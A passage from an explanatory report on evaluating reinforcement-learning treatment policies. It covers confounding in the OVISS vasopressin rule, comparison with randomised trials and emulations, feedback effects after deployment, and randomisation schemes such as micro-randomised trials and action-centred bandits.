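
| True effect | Recovered effect, after subtracting the bias found at zero |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.026 (the bias itself) |
| −0.04 | −0.030 |
| −0.10 | −0.077 |
| −0.20 | −0.153 |

The 24% to 26% loss comes from these simulations. In the first row, a useless drug appears to lower disability by 0.026 points. That is +0.0043 on the reward scale, which is larger than the residualised gain of +0.0033. Rhee calls this bias conservative because it is negative, but a negative effect on the Rankin scale is a benefit.

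The test also covers only the average effect of statins, not the policy's gain. To test the whole procedure, a designer could simulate outcomes in which anticoagulants lower disability by 0.10 points and no other treatment has any effect. A frozen policy that gives anticoagulants to an extra 5% of patients then has a true gain of $0.05\times0.10/6$, or about 0.0008. Rhee calculates that the study could reliably detect gains of about 0.006 to 0.010, so it would probably miss this one. The designer should then repeat the test with no treatment effect, and again with a severity measure that influences the simulated outcomes and the doctors' choices but is hidden from the evaluation.

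## Checking against trials and keeping the estimate valid in use

A randomised trial assigns treatment by chance, so the groups are alike on average, even in characteristics nobody recorded. A trial of the same decision is therefore the best check on an effect estimated from records. Vasopressin in septic shock is a useful test case because it has a learned treatment rule, two large randomised trials and several recent trial emulations.

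### The OVISS rule for starting vasopressin

The OVISS study, by Kalimouttou and colleagues, used records of 14,453 patients. The team trained a rule for starting vasopressin on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it mainly on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. The rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of these test patients, compared with the 31% whom doctors treated, and would typically have started it at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20 µg/kg/min, compared with the doctors' 0.37.

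The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal of the study for intensive-care doctors, lists the points that made up the reward. Death subtracted 20 points and each hour of survival added 1. A fall in SOFA added 3, and lower lactate, restored blood pressure and a lower norepinephrine dose added 1 each. According to the appraisal, if we count only survival and death, a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies there after 44. A patient who dies after 100 hours scores 80, more than three times the score of the one who left after 24. Discounting narrows the gap only to 56 against 21. This is the same problem with episodes of different lengths, but here it favours slow recoveries.

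Kalimouttou and colleagues evaluated the rule by recording whether the doctors' action matched it in each hour. After inverse-propensity weighting to adjust for recorded differences between patients, the odds of death in hospital were lower when care agreed with the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 40% of patients would otherwise die, that corresponds to about 35%. Importance sampling also favoured the rule.

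The result depended on choices that had little to do with medicine. It was no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps or with equal weights for the parts of the reward. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11).

Kalimouttou and colleagues report an E-value of 1.46, so a fairly modest hidden factor could explain the whole association. Applying the same formula to the end of the interval nearest no effect gives about 1.27. When they added hospital and unit features to the model, the odds ratio in the Pittsburgh data was 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01).

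They also ran two negative controls, which are weaker checks for confounding than they appear. The first tested whether agreement with the learned rule predicted death in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour. It didn't, but severe illness doesn't make death more likely in odd hours either, so a badly confounded study would pass this test. In the second, they replaced the learned rule with "start vasopressin two hours after shock begins" and found an odds ratio of 1.10 (0.94 to 1.30). This is a strange choice of sham rule, because if early vasopressin saves lives, agreement with the rule should be associated with fewer deaths.

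### Why agreement with a rule is confounded

CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* quotes an intensive-care doctor who says that OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes better decisions than clinicians, but does show that outcomes are better when vasopressin starts earlier. The second conclusion doesn't follow either if it means that earlier treatment caused the improvement, because the study didn't assign patients to treatment that agreed with the learned rule.

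Suppose vasopressin has no effect, and a rule recommends it for 500 patients with identical records. Doctors judge 100 of them to be beyond help and give the drug to only 10 of these. In this group, 90% die with or without the drug. Doctors treat 190 of the other 400, and 40% die with or without the drug. Mortality is then 42.5% among patients whose care agreed with the rule and 55% among the rest, so following the rule seems to save one patient in eight even though the drug does nothing. If doctors had instead reserved the drug for patients who looked worse than their records suggested, following the rule would have seemed harmful.

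Care can also agree with a policy automatically, because the patient never meets its criteria for treatment. de Nadal (2026), in *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, studied 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol says to start vasopressin when norepinephrine reaches 0.25 µg/kg/min and to withhold it below that dose. Mortality was 30.6% when care followed the protocol and 52.6% when it didn't. But the reported figures imply that 63 of the 98 patients whose care followed the protocol never received vasopressin, because their norepinephrine dose never reached the threshold. The difference in mortality remained after adjustment for SOFA and other measures of illness, with an odds ratio for death of 2.27 when care departed from the protocol, though de Nadal warns that confounding could explain it.

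The two rules also conflict. Starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20 matches the median for the OVISS rule but breaches de Nadal's protocol. Agreement with the rule was associated with lower mortality in both studies, which suggests that agreement partly reflects something else, such as attentive care or a predictable illness. Kalimouttou and colleagues themselves suggest that early vasopressin may reflect closer monitoring. The classic example of this problem is the Coronary Drug Project, a heart trial from the 1970s. Among men given a placebo, 15% of those who took most of their pills died within five years, compared with 28% of those who didn't.

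### What the trials and the emulations compared

The Vasopressin and Septic Shock Trial (VASST), published in 2008, randomly assigned 778 patients to low-dose vasopressin or additional norepinephrine. Patients were eligible only after needing norepinephrine for at least six hours, according to Critical Care Reviews. The vasopressin group started the study drug an average of 12 hours after meeting the entry criteria, according to NEJM Clinician. After 28 days, 35.4% of the vasopressin group and 39.3% of the norepinephrine group had died, a difference that chance could explain. Among patients with less severe shock, death rates were 26.5% and 35.7%, respectively. VANISH, published in 2016, compared vasopressin with norepinephrine as the first vasopressor, with kidney failure as the main outcome.

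Two trial emulations from 2026 used the same two American databases, which were also among the OVISS test data. In *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) asked whether adding vasopressin within three hours of shock onset reduced deaths. In *Early adjunctive vasopressin was not associated with a lower 7-day risk of ...*, Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied whether early vasopressin helped patients with cirrhosis avoid dialysis. A third emulation, the preprint *Timing of Vasopressin Initiation and In-Hospital Mortality in Norepinephrine-Defined Shock*, compared early with delayed vasopressin.

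| Study | Patients | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVISS | Septic shock, on norepinephrine | Care that agreed with the rule or didn't | Death in hospital | Odds ratio 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91) |
| VASST (randomised) | On norepinephrine for at least six hours | Vasopressin or more norepinephrine | Death within 28 days | 35.4% and 39.3%, not significant |
| VANISH (randomised) | Early septic shock | Vasopressin or norepinephrine as first drug | Days free of kidney failure | No improvement |
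| Zhang, Han and colleagues | Septic shock, just started norepinephrine | Vasopressin added within three hours, or norepinephrine alone | Death in hospital within 14 days | +1.6 points (−7.8 to +5.5) |
| Zhang, Miao and colleagues | Cirrhosis, on norepinephrine, with or without sepsis | Vasopressin within six hours or not | New dialysis by day 7 | Odds ratio 1.30 (0.84 to 2.01) |
| *Timing of Vasopressin Initiation* | Received vasopressin within 24 hours | Started before or after six hours | Death in hospital | Odds ratios 0.69 and 0.81 in two databases |

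The last study has the most favourable result, but its comparison is the hardest to interpret. At hour six, nobody knows which untreated patients will need vasopressin by hour 24. Suppose again that the drug does nothing and that 40% of all patients die. Doctors treat 200 of 1,000 patients early, and 40% of them die. Of the other 800, 600 improve without vasopressin and 30% of them die, while 200 get worse, receive the drug late, and 70% die. Mortality is then 40% with early treatment and 70% with late treatment, because the study leaves out the patients who improved without the drug.

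Zhang, Han and colleagues avoid this by including patients who never got vasopressin. Before adjustment, mortality was 53.8% with vasopressin and 38.1% without it, and adjustment reduced the gap from nearly 16 points to 1.6. Of their comparisons, they consider this one the most exposed to confounding by indication, and its E-value is only 1.24. Vasopressin was associated with 7.3 points *higher* mortality in patients on less than 0.25 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine (or its equivalent), and with 4.9 points lower mortality in those on higher doses. By contrast, VASST's subgroups suggested a benefit in milder shock, and OVISS also favours treating at lower doses. None of these subgroup results is firm enough to base a threshold on.

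The same study shows how much better a learned policy can look when it is scored on the patients used to build it. Zhang, Han and colleagues fitted a small decision tree that chose between norepinephrine alone, norepinephrine with vasopressin, and norepinephrine with epinephrine. Estimated mortality under the tree was 27.9% in the patients used to build it but 37.9% in patients left out of the fitting, slightly worse than the estimate for giving everyone epinephrine.

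The kidney results also don't fully agree. In VANISH, 25.4% of patients on vasopressin needed dialysis, compared with 35.3% on norepinephrine. OVISS found that care that matched its rule was associated with less dialysis, with an odds ratio of 0.47. Zhang, Miao and colleagues found no such benefit in cirrhosis, and their interval excludes a benefit as large as the one in VANISH. Their result is compatible with VANISH, because cirrhosis damages the kidneys in ways vasopressin may not help, and a quarter or more of the comparison group received vasopressin later.

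*ABC'S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, with a risk ratio for death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04). If 40% of patients would otherwise die, that is two fewer deaths per 100, with a range from five fewer to nearly two more. The five-point benefit implied by OVISS is at the favourable end of that range. The trials didn't test the OVISS rule, so they can't refute it, and better timing could produce a larger benefit than vasopressin has on average. Together, the studies support using vasopressin to raise blood pressure and reduce norepinephrine, and they support a trial of earlier treatment. They don't justify a reward that credits early vasopressin with saving five lives per 100 patients.

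One trial directly tests when to start vasopressin. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Trial* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which compares starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.1 or 0.4 µg/kg/min in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital switches between the two thresholds every month, in random order, and patients stay on the threshold in use when they enter the trial. The main outcome is death within 28 days, and the plan was to end enrolment in July 2025.

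The trial's results matter more for the OVISS rule than another analysis of old records would, but a neutral result would not rule out a small benefit. The trial's planned size gives it an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%. Only about 70% of the patients were expected to reach the lower threshold, so mortality among those patients would have to fall by nearly eight percentage points to produce that overall fall.

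### How often emulated trials match real ones

In a broader test, the RCT-DUPLICATE project used American insurance claims to emulate 32 randomised drug trials. The results, published in JAMA in 2023, had a correlation of 0.82 with those of the trials. In about two-thirds of the pairs, the emulation's estimate fell within the trial's 95% interval. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the team could emulate closely and 0.53 for the other 16. The team made this split after seeing the results, so the contrast may be somewhat exaggerated.

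A 2024 reanalysis by Rachel Heyard and colleagues traced most of the excess disagreement to three differences in design. Some treatments began in hospital, where claims data don't show them well. Some trials made patients stop an existing drug at randomisation. Some drugs had effects that take a long time to appear. Agreement is also easier to reach when both groups start a drug for the same reason. Patients given either of two blood thinners for the same heart condition are fairly similar, but doctors add vasopressin because norepinephrine is failing, so the patients who get it differ from those who don't.

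Intensive-care records contain hospital treatments that claims data lack, but severity changes by the hour, so someone designing a reward for sepsis treatment should take little reassurance from the project's better figures. The review *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* covers a related question, whether to start vasopressors before giving all the planned fluid. It found two large trials with neutral results and observational studies that disagreed with one another, and it attributed the disagreement mainly to confounding by severity and to different definitions of "early" and "complete".

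Matching a trial's average effect is also not enough to validate a treatment-effect reward, which has to reflect how the effect differs between patients. A system can correctly estimate that a drug saves two patients in 100 and still be wrong about which patients it saves.

### What deployment does to the reference

Suppose a designer obtains a sound estimate, and a hospital that treats 1,000 patients a year like the woman in septic shock starts using the policy. Before the launch, 700 of them stayed on norepinephrine alone each year, enough to estimate their survival rate to within about four percentage points. Once doctors follow advice to add vasopressin in 95% of cases, only 50 patients a year receive the reference treatment, norepinephrine alone, and the margin of error widens to about 14 points.

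Doctors had reasons for overriding the advice for those 50 patients. If most were beyond help, perhaps only 10% survive, and a model retrained on them would estimate the benefit of vasopressin at $45 - 10 = 35$ points instead of five. If most were already recovering, perhaps 70% survive, and the drug would seem to lower survival by 25 points.

Errors that favour the current policy last longer than those that count against it. The first error persists because the program keeps recommending vasopressin, so few patients go without it. The second tends to correct itself, because once the program stops recommending the drug, hundreds of patients stay on norepinephrine alone and their outcomes show that the model was wrong.

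Keeping the old reference model doesn't solve the problem. Suppose better nursing raises everyone's survival by five percentage points after the launch. Survival with vasopressin rises from 45% to 50%, while the old model still predicts 40% without it. The observed-minus-reference reward for the drug is now ten points, but five of those come from better nursing.

Filling in the missing outcomes with the model's predictions is worse. Suppose the model predicts 40% survival on the reference, and half of the 50 patients who receive it survive. If the team adds predicted outcomes for the other 950 and retrains, the new estimate is 40.5%. Treating all 1,000 outcomes as real data gives a margin of error of about three percentage points, although only 50 were observed. Each further update would bring the estimate closer to the model's earlier prediction. The model-generated expert labels in Qin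 and colleagues' system carry the same risk.

Zhao adds that clinicians may accept, change, delay or ignore advice, so patients are treated under a joint policy of program and staff. Staff may also document care differently once they know a program uses the record, which changes the model's inputs even if patients stay the same.

### Leaving part of the choice to chance

The remedy is to keep giving some patients the reference treatment at random, with a known probability. If a tenth of the 1,000 patients are randomly assigned to norepinephrine alone, they are comparable with the other 900, and one year of data gives the difference in survival with a standard error of about five percentage points. An even split would reduce it to about three. The information grows with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of treatment, so a 90:10 split needs nearly three times as many patients for the same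 precision.

This is easier in mobile health. HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages people to walk. In its first trial, which Predrag Klasnja and colleagues published in 2019, the app randomised each of 44 adults up to five times a day to receive a suggestion or no message. This is a *micro-randomised trial*, in which the same person is randomised again at every decision. The reference was no message, and the outcome was the person's step count over the next 30 minutes.

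A suggestion added 35 steps to an average of 253, a rise of 14% that was not quite statistically significant. The rise was 66% at the start of the study and shrank over the six weeks. A program trained on the first few days would have overestimated the value of later suggestions. Researchers could detect the decline because randomisation continued throughout the study, so there were always moments without a suggestion for comparison.

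The effect over 30 minutes is immediate, so summing it across messages has the weakness described earlier. A message may get someone walking now but make them ignore the next ten messages. Zhao also warns that better health is a separate question from a short-term change in behaviour.

An *action-centred bandit* learns from this kind of randomisation while it adapts. A bandit is a learning program that chooses actions for their immediate reward. Kristjan Greenewald and colleagues proposed the action-centred version in 2017 with HeartSteps in mind. Let $A$ be 1 if the app sends a message and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p$ be the known probability of sending one. The number of steps is

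$$r = g(s) + A\,\tau(s) + \text{noise}$$

Here $g(s)$ is how much the person would walk without a message, which may be complicated and change from day to day, and $\tau(s)$ is the effect of the message. Multiplying the outcome by $A - p$ removes $g$ on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[(A-p)\,r \mid s] = p(1-p)\,\tau(s)$$

Suppose a person would walk 250 steps without a message and 285 with one, and the app sends a message with probability $p = 0.6$. The product is $0.4 \times 285 = 114$ when the app sends a message and $-0.6 \times 250 = -150$ when it doesn't. The average is $0.6 \times 114 - 0.4 \times 150 = 8.4$, and dividing by $0.6 \times 0.4$ gives the effect of 35 steps. If the person were on the way to work and would walk 500 steps without a message and 535 with one, the calculation would still give 35.

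The program therefore needs no correct model of the reference outcome, which is the hardest part of a treatment-effect reward to estimate from hospital records. The R-learner uses the same idea, but has to estimate $p$ from doctors' past choices. The app sets $p$ itself, so confounding cannot enter. It must keep $p$ away from 0 and 1, even when it is confident, or the reference disappears again. (The outcome is still noisy, and subtracting a rough prediction of $g$ helps with that.)

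### Where randomising would be wrong

Withholding a walking suggestion does little harm, but if adding vasopressin saves five patients in 100, assigning 100 patients a year to norepinephrine alone would lead to five more deaths a year. Nobody should randomise patients to an option that doctors have good reason to think is worse, such as no vasopressor at all for septic shock, however useful the data would be.

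Randomisation is defensible when competent doctors disagree and the evidence doesn't settle the matter. Peltan and colleagues chose two thresholds within current practice, left doctors free to depart from them, and had an independent board review safety every six months. A hospital that adopts a vasopressin policy could similarly keep a randomised comparison by randomising the threshold for patients whose estimated effect is close to zero, excluding those with a clear reason for either option. The result would apply only to the patients it randomised.

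Micro-randomisation would be a poor fit for vasopressin, even where both options are acceptable. Starting and stopping the drug at random at every review could destabilise a patient, and its effects may last beyond the next four hours. Randomising once per patient, or by hospital and month as in VASSPR, avoids both problems. A randomisation programme also needs ethical review, a decision about consent and a rule for ending randomisation once one option is clearly better.

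### From silent running to a randomised trial

Zhao sorts the evidence for a learned policy into six levels: formulating the problem, identifying the effect, estimating the policy's value, stress testing, prospective evaluation and monitoring after launch. A higher level doesn't replace a lower one, and Zhao asks each study to state the highest level it has reached. OVISS has been validated externally on old records but hasn't been tested prospectively. The remaining steps for a vasopressin program could look like this.

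1. **Silent running.** The program receives live data and records its advice, but nobody treating the patient sees it. The team checks whether measurements arrive in time, how often the program abstains and whether its advice is ever dangerous. This step cannot measure benefit, because care hasn't changed and a comparison by agreement would be confounded as before.
2. **Limited use.** A few units see the advice and can override it. The team records what the doctors saw, what they did and why, and how long it took. Frequent overrides for the same reason may reveal a confounder that the records omit.
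3. **A randomised trial.** Chance decides which patients or units get the advice, and the comparison is usual care without it. The analysis keeps everyone in the group they were assigned to, whether or not doctors followed the program, because those who follow it will again differ from those who don't.
4. **Monitored use.** The team tracks treatments, outcomes, overrides and changes in the data, and decides in advance what would make it withdraw the program. Some continued randomisation, where it is ethical, keeps the reference up to date.

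The size of the trial depends heavily on which evidence is used to predict the effect. A trial would need about 3,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall in mortality from 40% to 35% implied by OVISS. It would need nearly 19,000 to have the same chance of detecting the two-percentage-point fall suggested by the meta-analysis. Both figures assume that every doctor follows the advice and that randomisation is by patient, so a real trial would need more.

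### Learned policies tested on patients

Some learned policies have been used to treat patients, mostly where outcomes appear quickly. In a 2023 Nature Medicine study, Guangyu Wang and colleagues trained a program on hospital records to recommend insulin doses for type 2 diabetes, then tried it on 16 inpatients. Their average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L. This shows the system can work on a ward, but the trial had no comparison group, and glucose often improves in hospital anyway.

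The REINFORCE trial, which Julie Lauffenburger and colleagues published in 2024, randomly assigned 60 people with diabetes to receive either text messages chosen by a reinforcement learning program or no messages. Adherence to medication was 13.6 percentage points higher with the messages (95% interval 1.7 to 27.1). This shows that the programme as a whole worked better than no messages. Testing whether the learning added anything would require a third group that received the same kinds of messages chosen at random.
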